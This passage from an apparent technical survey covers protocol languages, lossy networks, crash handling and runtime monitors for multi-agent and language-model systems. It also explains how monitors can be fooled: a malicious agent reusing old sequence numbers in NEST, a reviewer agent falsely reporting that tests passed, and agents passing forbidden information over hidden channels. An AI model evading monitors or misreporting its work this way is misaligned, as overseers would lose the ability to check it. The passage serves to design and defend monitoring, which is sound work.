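- **Decide:** the adapter computes the available forms Q from H_a, and a decision maker d returns a set of completed messages T = d(Q). If T passes the check, the adapter adds it to both H_a and O_a.

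A message is lost if the transmit step never happens for it, delayed if the step happens late, and reordered if the step happens first for a later message. The message stays in O_x, so the network can transmit it again, but adding a message to a set that already contains it has no effect. The rules thus model a bag that can also lose and duplicate messages. The implementation uses UDP, an internet protocol that guarantees neither delivery nor order.

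Christie and colleagues prove that agents following these rules can reach only states the protocol allows, even if messages get lost. They also prove that, for every run the protocol allows, some set of decision makers can produce it if all messages arrive. Neither theorem guarantees progress after a loss, since the network may never transmit the message an agent needs.

The receive check as printed is too strict for the paper's example. It rejects a message if the receiver already has a value for one of the message's "out" parameters, even if the two values agree. A Quote that arrives after Rescind would fail because Rescind has already provided the price. Rejecting only conflicting values would fix the definition and match the paper's explanation. The 2012 semantics also lets a receiver learn a value early from another message.

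Another limitation is that the decide rule is a single step, which assumes that no message arrives while the decision maker is working. Christie and colleagues use this assumption to justify a faster check that only compares the new messages with one another. But a language model may take a minute to complete a Buy form, and Rescind could arrive in the meantime. Christie and colleagues note that if decision makers run concurrently, the adapter must check their output against the history again, which would stop the outdated Buy.

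### How it compares with session types

In tutorial notes titled *Programming for Autonomy*, Chopra and Singh (2020) call BSPL a "superior alternative to session types". The detailed case is in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems*, which they wrote with Christie. It compares BSPL with four other languages, including Scribble, which is based on session types:

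| Criterion | Scribble | BSPL |
|---|---|---|
| Several enactments at once | partly | yes |
| Consistent values within an enactment | no | yes |
| Basis for tracking commitments between agents | partly | yes |
| Messages that may cross in transit | no | yes |
| Taking part in unrelated protocols | no | yes |
| Asynchronous communication | yes | yes |
| Unordered delivery | no | yes |

BSPL is the only one of the five that meets all seven criteria. This is weak evidence that it is better overall, because its developers chose the criteria. The individual examples are more informative.

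BSPL's advantage is clearest when messages may cross, meaning that each agent sends its message before receiving the other's. In one example, after a buyer sends a request, the buyer may pay and the seller may ship in either order. A BSPL designer makes both messages depend on the request. A global type lists one message after another, so it can allow payment first or shipment first, but it can't allow the two messages to cross. Scribble rejects the protocol because neither agent can decide the order for both.

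The objection to Scribble in an indirect-payment example is weaker. A buyer accepts an offer and then instructs a bank to pay the seller, so the bank's transfer may reach the seller before the acceptance does. Scribble leaves the transfer in its channel until the seller has read the acceptance. Chopra and his co-authors consider this interference, since the seller may want to use the information at once. The delay is a drawback for such a seller, but the Scribble protocol still works correctly.

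The comparison's conclusion about unrelated protocols also depends on reading an agent's local protocol strictly, as a complete list of the messages it may ever handle. Under that reading, a seller that also contacts a supplier violates its protocol with the buyer. Session-type systems usually let a program take part in several sessions over separate channels, although their guarantee against deadlock may then cover only each session by itself.

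Basic Scribble checks that an item is text, but not that the request and the offer name the same item. Other work on session types has addressed this. For instance, the toolchain in *Statically Verified Refinements for Multiparty Protocols* lets designers add conditions on message contents.

Session-type researchers do not seem to have published a direct reply. Raymond Hu, one of Scribble's developers, advised Chopra and his co-authors on the language. They expect that Scribble might do better in a comparison of what tools can verify or how easily programmers can write correct code, and they mention its Java and Python implementations.

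They also report earlier criticism of BSPL. Winikoff, Yadav and Padgham found it "more of a core calculus than a usable notation", and Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi noted that it lacked a development environment. The developers have continued to work on tools, and *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2025) describes an extensive set of software for building such agents.

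### Orders that carry no information

BSPL can put two messages in order only if the sender of the later one needs information that the earlier one provides. Often this dependency already exists, as when a bank needs to know the amount before it can transfer money. But sometimes the order is only a convention. In a fast-food restaurant, customers pay before they get their food, although either could come first. Singh handles this by adding a token that the payment message sets and the delivery message requires.

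The token costs no extra message in the restaurant, because the payment goes to whoever provides the food. Alice's booking does need one, because Bob has to confirm the cancellation before she can safely contact Carol:

```
Alice → Bob: Cancel[out trip key, out cancelled]
Bob → Alice: Receipt[in trip key, in cancelled, out freed]
Alice → Carol: Reserve[in trip key, in freed, out reserved]
```

If Reserve required only *cancelled*, Alice could send it immediately after Cancel, and Reserve might still arrive before Cancel. Carol also sees the value of *freed*, because every message contains its "in" parameters. A designer should therefore use a meaningless token as the value when the receiver doesn't need to know the reason for the order.

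BSPL cannot directly require one message to arrive before another. In Desai and Singh's shipping example, a BSPL designer can only require the shipper to know the merchant's order before it answers the customer's status request. This is enough if only the answer matters, but not if another party acts on which message arrived first, as the rental platform did.

An agent also cannot use arrival order as information. In one of the protocols that work with mailboxes but not with peer-to-peer FIFO, the reviewer handles Code and Brief in whatever order they arrive, without being told which branch the planner chose. If the reviewer's later messages depended on the branch, a BSPL designer would need to include the branch as a parameter.

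Fixed values complicate updates. A seller cannot change a price within an enactment, so the designer has to add a version number to the key and treat each new price as a separate instance. To close the negotiation, the protocol also needs a message that conflicts with any later version.

Finally, an agent that can receive messages in any order may not know whether it has received them all. If the planner's Done arrives before an Item, the Item is still valid in BSPL and the coder can keep it. But the coder can no longer take Done to mean that the list is complete. The planner can include the total number of Items in its Done message, and the coder's program can check that it has received that many before it starts work.

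## Lost messages and crashed agents

Most guarantees described so far depend on every message eventually arriving. If the network loses a message, or its sender crashes before sending it, the role expecting it may wait forever. Timeouts and retries let the role move on, but it must then act without knowing what the other agents have received.

### The two generals

Two generals have camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger on the way. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analyse this puzzle, which Gray introduced in 1978. They show that no exchange of messages can guarantee a joint attack, even on a night when every messenger gets through:

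1. General A sends B a message proposing an attack at dawn. B will not attack without it, and A doesn't know whether it arrived, so A needs an answer first.
2. B receives the message and sends an acknowledgement. B knows that A is waiting for it, so B cannot attack without knowing that it arrived.
3. A receives the acknowledgement and now has to acknowledge that, and so on.

Exchanging more messages does not help. Suppose a protocol guaranteed that the generals only ever attack together, and consider the run in which they attack after the fewest delivered messages. That number cannot be zero, because the generals start without a plan. The general who sent the last delivered message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it had been lost. The other general would then have to attack too, so they would attack after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts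 the choice of run.

Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Generals who are certain to attack together have common knowledge of the attack, but each delivered message adds at most one level of "everyone knows". If all messages after any given point may be lost, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages arriving. The time on a shared clock is one such fact. As with implementability, more capable agents would do no better.

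Uncertain delivery times can prevent common knowledge even when the network loses no messages. Suppose machine R2 sends a message to machine D2, and both know that delivery takes either no time or exactly one second. R2 can be sure that D2 has the message only after one second. D2 cannot tell how long delivery took, so it has to wait one second after receiving the message to be sure that R2 knows it arrived. R2 therefore has to wait until two seconds after sending to be sure that D2 knows this. Each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the machines never reach it. If they share a clock, R2 can include the sending time in the message. One second after that time, it is common knowledge that R2 sent the message.

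### Which goals survive

The table shows what two agents can guarantee if, like the generals, neither acts unless some message has arrived.

| Goal | All messages may get lost | Messages arrive, with no time limit | Messages arrive within a known time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both act at exactly the same moment | no | no | with a shared clock |
| Both act within a fixed time of each other | no | no | yes |
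| If either acts, the other eventually acts | no | yes | yes |
| B acts only after A has acted | yes | yes | yes |

Alice can therefore make sure that Bob has her cancellation by waiting for his receipt before she reserves Carol's flat. But no protocol can guarantee that Bob releases the dates if and only if Alice eventually makes the new reservation. If every copy of his receipt is lost, Bob has released the dates but Alice never reserves the flat. The sender of a protocol's last message cannot know whether it arrived, so the protocol must let the sender stop anyway.

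Weaker guarantees are often enough. If losses are random, the generals can make a joint attack very likely by sending many messengers. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) proposes a revised notion of common knowledge that works in settings where the traditional kind does not arise, but it does not give the generals a safe way to attack.

The limits also change if agents may act on silence. In an example from Halpern and Moses that amounts to a heartbeat, two agents with synchronised clocks send each other "OK" every minute, as long as every earlier "OK" has arrived on time. If a message fails, its receiver notices within a minute and stops sending, and the other agent notices a minute later. Both agents can therefore stop work within a minute of each other after any loss, although they could not guarantee to start work together. Designers can use this by making agents default to the safe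 option when they hear nothing, for example by giving them permissions that expire unless renewed.

### Three tries and no answer

Suppose Alice's program sends Carol a reservation over a network that loses each message with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Carol's program acknowledges every copy it receives. If no acknowledgement arrives, Alice's program sends the reservation again, making at most three attempts in total.

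The reservation never reaches Carol with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. A single attempt produces no acknowledgement with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, because either the reservation or the acknowledgement may get lost. All three attempts go unanswered with probability 0.19³ ≈ 0.0069. If Alice hears nothing, the probability that Carol has the reservation anyway is

1 − 0.001 / 0.0069 ≈ 0.85.

| Attempts | Request never arrives | No acknowledgement returns | Request arrived, given no acknowledgement |
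|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.036 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0069 | 85% |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.00025 | 96% |

So the more attempts go unanswered, the more likely it is that the request got through. This conclusion depends heavily on the losses being independent. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that Carol's program is down the whole time. The probability of three unanswered attempts is then about 0.0168, of which about 0.0110 comes from cases where the reservation never arrived. The chance that Carol has it falls to about 35%. Alice usually won't know these figures well enough to rely on either conclusion.

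If a tool reports the timeout to a language model as "failed", the model may reasonably book another flat. In the original example, Alice would then have two flats 85% of the time. The accurate report would be "outcome unknown". The safe next step is to resend the same reservation with the same identifier, or to ask Carol whether she already has it.

Some actions do not allow this, such as a payment through a service that does not recognise repeated requests. The designer then has to choose between trying once and risking no payment, or retrying and risking a double payment. Carol could also hold the flat until noon and release it unless Alice confirms. That limits how long a forgotten reservation blocks the flat, but if the reply to Alice's confirmation is lost, she again doesn't know whether she has the flat.

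### Building an ordered channel on a lossy network

Retries and identifiers can also provide the peer-to-peer FIFO channels that most of the theory assumes. The alternating-bit protocol, which Bartlett, Scantlebury and Wilkinson published in 1969, needs only one extra bit per message:

1. The sender marks its first message 0 and repeats it until it gets an acknowledgement marked 0. It then does the same for the next message with a 1, and continues to alternate.
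2. The receiver starts by expecting a 0. If a message has the expected bit, the receiver passes it on and expects the other bit next. If not, the receiver discards it as a copy.
3. In both cases, the receiver returns an acknowledgement with the bit it received.

The receiver gets every message in order, as long as the network does not reorder messages and a message that the sender keeps repeating eventually gets through. No protocol can guarantee delivery if the network may lose everything from some point on. Longer sequence numbers work the same way but let the sender have several messages in transit at once.

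If the network can reorder messages, one bit is not enough. Suppose a planner is sending a coder a list of items:

1. The planner sends Item 1 with a 0. This copy is slow, so the planner sends another, which arrives.
2. Item 2 arrives with a 1.
3. The planner sends Item 3 with a 0, but the slow copy of Item 1 arrives first. The coder accepts it as a new item and acknowledges a 0.
4. The planner takes this as the acknowledgement of Item 3. When the real Item 3 arrives, the coder discards it as a copy.

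Sequence numbers that never repeat prevent a receiver from mistaking an old copy for a new message. Wang and Zuck proved in 1989 that, if the network can both reorder and duplicate messages, no protocol with a finite set of distinct packets can transmit sequences of every length. TCP reuses its 32-bit sequence numbers, but relies on old copies disappearing from the network before their numbers are reused.

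Even unlimited numbers can't prevent errors if an agent forgets them. If the coder crashes and restarts with its memory erased, a repeated copy of Item 1 looks new, so the coder handles the item twice. Fekete, Lynch, Mansour and Spinelli proved in 1993 that if crashes erase the machines' memory, no protocol can make an unreliable network reliable. The usual remedy is to keep the numbers on disk. For a language-model agent, the messaging program has to do this, because the model's context may be shortened or cleared at any time.

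### Crash branches in session types

Reliable delivery does not help a role waiting for an agent that has stopped running. *Generalised Multiparty Session Types with Crash-Stop Failures* (Barwell, Scalas and colleagues, 2022) added such failures to session types. In its model, a crashed agent never recovers. Channels deliver messages in order and without loss, unless the recipient has crashed. Every agent has a failure detector that accurately reports whether the agent it is waiting for has crashed.

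A designer handles a crash by adding a branch labelled *crash*. No agent can send this label. A role follows the branch when it is waiting for a message and finds that the sender has crashed. The designer can also declare some roles reliable, and waiting for a message from a reliable role requires no crash branch.

Barwell, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Crash-Stop Failures in Asynchronous Multiparty Session Types*, illustrate this with a logging service. A client asks an interface for a report, and the interface gets it from a logger. Only the client may crash:

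logger → interface : Trigger. client → interface : {Read. interface → logger : Read. logger → interface : Report. interface → client : Report.end, crash. interface → logger : Fatal.end}

Projection gives these local types:

| Role | Local type |
|---|---|
| Client | interface!Read. interface?Report.end |
| Logger | interface!Trigger. interface?{Read. interface!Report.end, Fatal.end} |
| Interface | logger?Trigger. client?{Read. logger!Read. logger?Report. client!Report.end, crash. logger!Fatal.end} |

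If the client crashes before sending Read, the interface detects the crash and sends Fatal to the logger. Fatal serves as a control message, because the logger takes no part in the exchange with the client and has no other way to detect that no request is coming. If the client crashes after its Read has reached the interface, the protocol continues as usual, but nobody receives the report. This case needs no crash branch because sending to a crashed agent has no effect on the sender.

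Barwell and colleagues prove that projection keeps its main guarantees when unreliable roles crash. If a global type is projectable, its local types still follow it step by step and are safe, deadlock-free and live. When a surviving role waits for a message, either the message arrives or the role takes a crash branch. These guarantees do not cover the crashed agent's work, which the protocol must assign to another agent if it still needs doing.

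Each role that may crash makes the protocol more complicated. If the logger could crash too, the interface would need a crash branch in both places where it waits for the logger. In each branch, it would have to give the client some other answer, because the client is waiting for a report. In the 2022 paper, Barwell and colleagues measure this growth for a client that looks up an address on a server. The system grows from 10 states and 15 transitions without crashes to 101 states and 427 transitions when the server may crash and a second server takes over. They used a model checker to verify such systems, because their theory had no global types from which to derive correct local ones.

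*Designing Asynchronous Multiparty Protocols with Crash-Stop Failures* (Barwell, Hou and colleagues, 2023) reintroduced global types and implemented them in Teatrino, a tool that reads a protocol written in an extended version of Scribble and generates Scala code with a handler for every crash the designer's assumptions permit. The 2025 paper omits the tool but adds a case study of atomic commit, in which several databases must all accept a transaction or all reject it. By the two generals argument, this is impossible on a network that may lose every message, but it is possible here because the model assumes lossless channels and accurate crash detection.

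The theorem assumes that crashes are detected accurately, which is hard to guarantee for language-model agents because one that takes ten minutes to answer looks the same from outside as one that has crashed. If the interface treats a slow client as crashed and sends Fatal, the client's Read may still arrive, and the theorem does not cover that case. It also does not cover an orchestrator that restarts a failed agent in the middle of the protocol, because it assumes that crashed agents never come back.

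### When late and lost look the same

*MAGπ* (Le Brun and Dardha, 2023) replaces the failure detector with timeouts. A role can attach a timeout branch to any receive and take it at any moment, even if the message is already on its way. This covers lost, late and reordered messages, crashes, and broken links, because the role does not need to know which of them occurred.

Reliability is also more flexible than in the crash-stop theory, because each role has its own list of roles it can rely on. In the main example, a tester checks whether a target is reachable and tells a reporter the result. The tester and the reporter might run on the same machine and rely on each other, but neither can rely on the target. The tester's local type begins

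target!ping. target?{pong. reporter!ok.end, timeout. target!ping. …}

and after three unanswered pings the tester sends the reporter *ko* instead of *ok*. Le Brun and Dardha prove that a well-typed program has a timeout branch wherever it waits for a role it cannot rely on, and has none where it waits only for reliable roles.

This guarantees that the program handles failures, but not that it handles them well. In the example, the target also has three chances to receive a ping, but it stops after sending a single *pong*. If that reply gets lost, the tester's remaining pings are useless. With a 0.1 chance of losing each message, and assuming no premature timeouts, the tester would report a working target as unreachable with probability

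0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1 ≈ 0.10.

A single attempt would give 0.19. If the target answered every ping, three attempts would give 0.0069. The protocol still passes every check, including those for safety and termination.

*MAGπ!* (2024) extends the language with replicated servers, which stay available for any number of requests. Such a server can answer every ping, so retries also protect against lost replies. Because it is always available, its replicated receives need no timeout branches.

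Timeouts also create the same problem as old copies in the alternating-bit protocol. If a role times out and asks again, a late reply to the first request may look like the answer to the second. This is harmless if the reply is *pong*, but if it is a price, the buyer may act on an outdated quote. The designer therefore has to include a request number in the message and have the buyer check it.

MAGπ lets a role wait for several senders at once, which the projections described earlier do not allow. In a second example, a client waits for an answer from either of two workers and accepts whichever reply arrives, or times out. But MAGπ uses the bottom-up method, so it has no global protocol to compare the result with, and some of its tests are undecidable unless the number of messages in transit is bounded.

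Peters, Nestmann and Wagner's fault-tolerant session types (2022) keep the global protocol. As Le Brun and Dardha describe them, the designer marks each communication that may fail and specifies whether the cause is a crash or a lost message. A role that receives nothing then continues with a default value or a default branch. Le Brun and Dardha doubt that the approach extends to other kinds of failure. The default also needs to be chosen with care, because if a missing verdict from a reviewer counts as approval, one lost message causes the review to be skipped.

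### Recovery policies outside the protocol

Crash and timeout branches make recovery part of the protocol, so a designer who wants five retries instead of three has to change the protocol for everyone. Mandrake, a programming model that Christie, Chopra and Singh published in 2022, leaves recovery to each agent. It uses BSPL protocols, which do not depend on message order and in which a repeated message has no further effect. A developer can therefore give an agent a recovery policy, such as resending a message until the expected reply arrives, without changing the protocol or asking the other agents to agree.

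A buyer that has sent Buy but not received the goods can resend the same message, for example every hour. If the first copy was lost, the repeat replaces it. If the seller already has the first copy, the repeat can prompt the seller to resend the goods or report on them. Waiting for the goods is a better test than waiting for an acknowledgement from the messaging layer, which shows only that the seller's program received the message, not that the seller acted on it.

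Such a policy cannot force a reply, so the buyer still has to decide when to give up. If it then wants to buy from someone else, it faces the same problem Alice had after three unanswered reservations, because the original seller may already have shipped the goods. A protocol can reduce this risk by letting the buyer request a cancellation and wait for the seller to confirm it, but the confirmation can get lost too.

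All of these methods deal with lost messages and crashed agents. They assume that any agent still running follows its local protocol, and Le Brun and Dardha list agents that send wrong messages as future work.

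## Runtime monitors for agents that cannot be checked in advance

If nobody can inspect an agent's program or predict what its model will send, a monitor can still check each message against the agent's local protocol.

Take the earlier protocol in which the planner gets a verdict on new features but not on fixes:

planner → coder : {Feature. coder → reviewer : NewCode. reviewer → planner : Verdict.end, Fix. coder → reviewer : Patch.end}

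The coder's monitor has four states:

| State | Message that fits | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Feature from the planner | Building |
| Start | Fix from the planner | Fixing |
| Building | NewCode to the reviewer | Done |
| Fixing | Patch to the reviewer | Done |

Any other message is a violation.

### What to do with a wrong message

Suppose the planner asks for a new feature and the coder sends the reviewer a Patch. The coder's monitor is in the state Building, where only NewCode fits. It can respond in several ways:

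| Response | What the reviewer gets | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the message on and report it | Patch | The reviewer stops, since a patch needs no verdict. The planner waits for a verdict. |
| Drop it | nothing | The reviewer waits for code and the planner waits for a verdict. |
| Hold it until it fits | nothing | Patch never fits on this branch, so both keep waiting. |
| Change it to NewCode | NewCode | Everyone finishes, but the reviewer treats a patch as a new feature. |
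| Return it to the coder with an error | nothing yet | The run continues if the coder then sends NewCode. |
| End the session for everyone | an error signal | Nobody waits, but the task remains unfinished. |

Only the coder's monitor can detect this violation. The reviewer's monitor accepts Patch because the reviewer never learns what the planner asked for.

Holding a message is more useful when the message is only early. If the coder sends NewCode before Feature has arrived, the monitor can hold NewCode and release it once Feature arrives.

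Letting a wrong message through can also block the correct ones behind it, as Larsen, Scalas and colleagues show in *NEST* (2026).

Most monitors based on session types drop messages that violate the protocol. Fowler, Haller and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioural Types for Heterogeneous Systems*, point out that this protects the receiver but may make the protocol impossible to complete. They suggest that a monitor could instead raise an error in the sender's program or ask for a revised message. This suits language models, which can read the error and try again. The retry may also be wrong, so the designer needs a limit on retries and a way to end the session when the agent reaches that limit.

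*On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) describes monitors that suppress, insert or replace actions. In its example, a server must answer each request before it accepts another. A monitor that suppresses every request prevents any observable violation, but it also blocks requests to a server that answers correctly. A better monitor lets the first request through and suppresses further ones until the server has answered.

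Aceto and colleagues prove that suppression is enough to enforce a broad class of safety properties, and they give a procedure that generates the monitors. But suppression cannot make a silent coder deliver its code. A monitor that inserts messages could send the reviewer a message that the coder has failed, if the protocol has a branch for that failure.

### What monitoring guarantees

*Monitoring Networks through Multiparty Session Types*, published by Bocchi, Chen and colleagues in 2013 and extended in 2017, provides the main theory of these monitors. Each agent has its own trusted monitor, so a message passes through the sender's monitor and then the receiver's. If an agent sends a message that violates the protocol, its monitor drops the message and stays in the same state, while the agent's program continues as if the message had been sent. If such a message reaches the receiver's monitor,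 the monitor removes it and the receiver's program keeps waiting.

In a cash machine example, a bank's server sends the client the account balance, which must be at least zero, and the client then withdraws money, deposits money or quits. If the server tries to send a balance of −100, its monitor drops the message. The server's program then waits for the client's choice while the client waits for the balance, so the session is stuck.

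Bocchi and colleagues prove four main properties:

| Property | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Local safety | An agent with a monitor sends only messages that its local protocol allows. | The monitor sees all the agent's messages. |
| Global safety | The same is true of every agent in the group. | Every agent has a monitor, or a type checker has approved its program. |
| Transparency | Adding monitors makes no difference that an outside observer could notice. | The agents already follow their local protocols. |
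| Session fidelity | Every step of the group matches a step of the global protocol. | The local protocols come from one global type, all agents have monitors, and the network does not alter messages. |

Fidelity is stronger than global safety. Suppose the planner sends Feature and an attacker changes it to Fix in transit. The planner's monitor approves Feature and the coder's monitor approves Fix, so both agents obey their local protocols. But they are on different branches of the protocol, and the planner will wait for a verdict that never comes.

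The four properties are weaker than implementability because none of them requires a run to finish. The stuck bank session therefore breaks none of them.

For arbitrary programs, the guarantee is stronger for what an agent sends than for what it can receive. A client whose program has no code for a failed login will get stuck even if the monitor correctly passes on the message LoginFail. The formal definition behind local safety requires a waiting program to accept every message that its protocol allows. The proof seems to assume that the program does this, since a monitor cannot make it do so.

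The theory also assumes that the network loses no messages. Its published rules let two messages in the same session swap order only if they have different senders and different receivers, which is stricter than peer-to-peer FIFO.

The argument for fidelity also seems to have a gap involving message order. One step assumes that a receiver can always accept a newly sent message after dealing with those already in transit. This is false for the earlier protocol in which the reviewer must read Brief before Code, because the coder may send first. The theorem therefore seems to need an extra condition that excludes such races.

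### Components that nobody can inspect

Bocchi and colleagues describe each agent as a program in a formal language. Van den Heuvel and colleagues assume much less. A component may be anything whose messages one can observe, provided that it meets three conditions:

- It never computes for ever without sending, receiving or ending.
- It is never ready to send and to receive at the same moment.
- It does nothing after it has ended.

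The second condition excludes some language-model agents, such as one that can either send a progress report or read a new instruction, whichever happens first.

Their main example is a login protocol that most projections reject:

μt. server → client : {Login. client → authoriser : Password. authoriser → server : Result.t, Quit.end}

The authoriser receives nothing after Quit, so it cannot tell whether a password is still coming. Van den Heuvel and colleagues solve this by having the monitors send control messages. Their method derives a separate protocol for each pair of roles. If the next step between two roles depends on a choice that only one of them saw, the method records a dependency, and the monitor of the role that saw the choice forwards the choice.

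Here, the authoriser depends on both the server and the client. After the server chooses Login or Quit, the server's and client's monitors each forward the choice to the authoriser's monitor. If one forwards Login and the other Quit, the authoriser's monitor raises an error. The method still rejects protocols in which two roles depend on a choice that neither saw.

The authoriser's program in this example also reads the forwarded labels. An existing component that does not understand them would therefore need an adapter, even though nobody has to inspect its internals.

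When a monitor finds a wrong message, it signals an error instead of dropping the message. For example, if the client's monitor expects Login but finds Quit, an error signal replaces the client, and the error then spreads to the server. The signal always spreads in the model, but on a real network it is another message that can get lost.

The central definition, called satisfaction, states what a component and its monitor must do together. They may send only what the protocol allows, must handle every message it lets others send them, and must act when it is their turn. Van den Heuvel and colleagues prove two results for networks in which every component satisfies its role:

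- Soundness: from any state that the network reaches, it can continue to a state that matches a point in the global protocol. No error ever occurs.
- Transparency: each component behaves the same with and without its monitor, apart from the forwarded labels, as long as the messages it receives follow the protocol.

Soundness covers progress, which Bocchi and colleagues' safety theorems do not, but it assumes good behaviour instead of enforcing it. Nobody can establish in advance that a language model will satisfy its role in every run. If the model does not, the designer gets an error signal but loses the guarantee that the group can continue.

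*On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and Practice* (Bartolo Burlò, Francalanza and Scalas, 2021) studies sessions between two parties, at least one of which is a black box. It proves that no monitor for black boxes can be both sound and complete. A sound monitor flags only components that violate the session type, and a complete monitor flags every component that does. The paper's monitors are sound, so they can miss components that violate the type.

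If every login succeeds, a runtime monitor cannot detect a client that is unable to handle a failed login. The client sends the same messages as a correct one, so a monitor that flagged it would have to flag correct clients as well.

### Monitors that see messages early

A monitor must also avoid blocking correct messages that arrive in an unexpected order. Larsen and colleagues examine this problem for monitors in programmable network switches, where the machines that run the agents cannot tamper with them. In their example, a bookseller's information service follows these steps:

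1. Receive a request from a customer.
2. Ask the review service for reviews.
3. Ask the details service for details.
4. Receive the reviews.
5. Receive the details.
6. Reply to the customer.

The reviews may arrive before the information service has asked for details. This is harmless, since the service can leave them in a queue until step 4. But a monitor that enforced the exact order of the list would drop the reviews because the request for details should come first. The service would then wait indefinitely for the reviews, even though no agent had made a mistake.

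NEST therefore generates a different state machine for the monitor. After step 2, the monitor accepts either the request for details or the reviews. It has nine states and ten transitions, compared with seven and six in the local protocol. It still rejects reviews that arrive before the service has asked for them.

A monitor with enough memory could hold the reviews until step 4 instead. Switches have little memory, so NEST must accept or reject each message immediately. Larsen and colleagues prove that their monitors never reject a message if all agents follow the protocol. The proof covers only protocols that meet certain conditions, and it assumes that the network does not lose messages, duplicate them, or reorder messages from the same sender.

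For real networks that use TCP, NEST numbers each sender's messages. The monitor remembers the last number it accepted from a sender and applies these rules to the next message that the agent sends:

| Number | Label | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Already used | any | Pass it on as a repeat, without changing state. |
| Next in order | fits | Pass it on and move to the next state. |
| Next in order | does not fit | Drop it and close the session permanently. |
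| Too high | fits | Drop it and wait for the missing messages. |

Closing the session prevents a rejected message from getting through later. If the session stayed open and the sender used the same number for a correct message, the monitor would then treat the rejected one as a repeat and pass it on. A malicious agent can still exploit the rule for repeats by putting an old number on a new message, which the monitor will pass on. Receiving programs that use NEST's own interface ignore such messages, but other programs may not.

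### When separate monitors miss a violation

Some violations are visible only to a monitor that observes several agents. Suppose a company allows a release only after its tests have passed:

tester → coder : Passed, then manager → deployer : Release.

Each agent takes part in only one message, so if the manager sends Release before the tester sends Passed, each of the four separate monitors still observes the correct message for its agent and none reports a violation. A single monitor that observes both the coder and the manager sees Release before Passed and can report the violation.

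Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi's 2017 algorithm, DecAMon, works out which agents need to share a monitor. It takes a global protocol and returns ways of dividing the agents into groups so that one monitor per group detects exactly the violations that a single central monitor would. Grouping is necessary when consecutive messages have no role in common, as here, or when different roles can start the branches of a choice.

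In the release protocol, it is enough to group either the tester or the coder with either the manager or the deployer. This gives four possible pairs, and the other two agents can keep separate monitors. The designer can choose a pair that runs on the same machine or belongs to the same organisation.

A shared monitor usually learns about distant messages through reports, which the network can also delay:

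| Actual order | Order in which the reports arrive | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, Release | Passed, Release | correct |
| Passed, Release | Release, Passed | false alarm |
| Release, Passed | Release, Passed | correct |
| Release, Passed | Passed, Release | missed violation |

Timestamps help if the clocks are accurate enough. Suppose the report on Passed is stamped 12:00:00.2 and the report on Release 12:00:00.3. If each clock may be wrong by up to 0.1 seconds, Release could have come first, so the monitor should report the order as unknown. The monitor also has to wait for late reports before reaching a verdict, and the release may have gone ahead by then.

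To prevent a violation, the shared monitor has to control at least one of the messages. It could hold Release until it receives a report that the coder received Passed. That enforces the rule whatever the network does to the reports, but a lost report would block the release indefinitely.

### Measurements on language-model agents

Researchers have measured runtime enforcement mostly on the actions of single agents. AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a language for writing rules that constrain an agent's actions at runtime. Each rule has a trigger (such as an attempt to run a command), a condition to check, and a response (such as stopping the action or asking the user). In tests, the rules prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of cases with agents that run code, and all hazardous actions by agents in simulated household tasks. Checking the rules took milliseconds.

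Results like these depend on how good the rules are. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules for the household tasks, about 96% of the flagged actions were hazardous, but the rules caught only about 71% of the hazards. Sikaroudi's airline agent likewise depended on its keyword test for a customer's "yes".

Checks that take milliseconds add little delay to model calls that take seconds. Rejecting a message adds a longer delay, because the model has to write another one while the other agents wait for it. Tests on single agents do not measure this wait or how often a group would get stuck after a monitor blocked a message.

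### Valid messages with false content

Monitors can check some of a message's content as well as its label. In the cash machine protocol, a withdrawal must be positive and no larger than the balance the server last reported. The monitors on both sides have this balance, so both can check the amount.

Other conditions use values that one side does not have. Suppose the planner sends the coder a budget, and the coder then sends the reviewer a cost that must be within it. The coder's monitor can check this, but the reviewer's monitor cannot because it has no record of the budget.

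Bocchi and colleagues accept a protocol for monitoring only if the sender and receiver of each message both know every value in its condition. When a type checker has approved all the programs, only the sender needs to know the values, because the receiver can rely on the sender to respect the condition. A monitor cannot rely on agents elsewhere in the network, so it has to check incoming values itself.

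Even when both monitors can check a condition, passing the check does not show that the reported values are true. If an account holds 50 and the server reports a balance of 100, a withdrawal of 80 passes every check. Similarly, a reviewer that ran no tests can still report, at the right time and in the right form, that all tests passed.

The designer can make this claim checkable by having the test runner send the monitor its results and an identifier for the exact version of the code. The monitor can then reject a verdict that does not match them. This check depends on the test runner being trustworthy instead of the reviewer, and the monitor still cannot check whether the tests cover the right things. A second language model could assess that, but its answer might also be wrong, and the theorems about monitors would not apply to it.

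## Communication outside the protocol

A monitor can check only the messages that pass through it, but agents can influence each other in other ways. One agent may save a file that another reads, or slow down a machine that both use. Any path outside the protocol's messages is a hidden channel. Hidden channels can make correctly delivered messages misleading and can mask a fault in the protocol. Agents can also use them to pass on information they are not allowed to share.

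### A telephone call between two computers

In *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), Lamport described how communication outside the protocol affects the ordering of events. The computers in his system order events with logical clocks, which are counters. Each computer raises its counter at every event and includes the value in every message it sends. A computer that receives a higher value raises its own counter above it. An event that could have influenced another through messages therefore has the lower number.

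Suppose someone enters a request on computer A and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a request on computer B. If A's counter stands at 40 and B's at 12, the friend's request gets the lower number and goes first. No message in the system connects the two requests, so the system has no record that A's came first. Lamport points out that no algorithm can guarantee the right order using only events inside the system.

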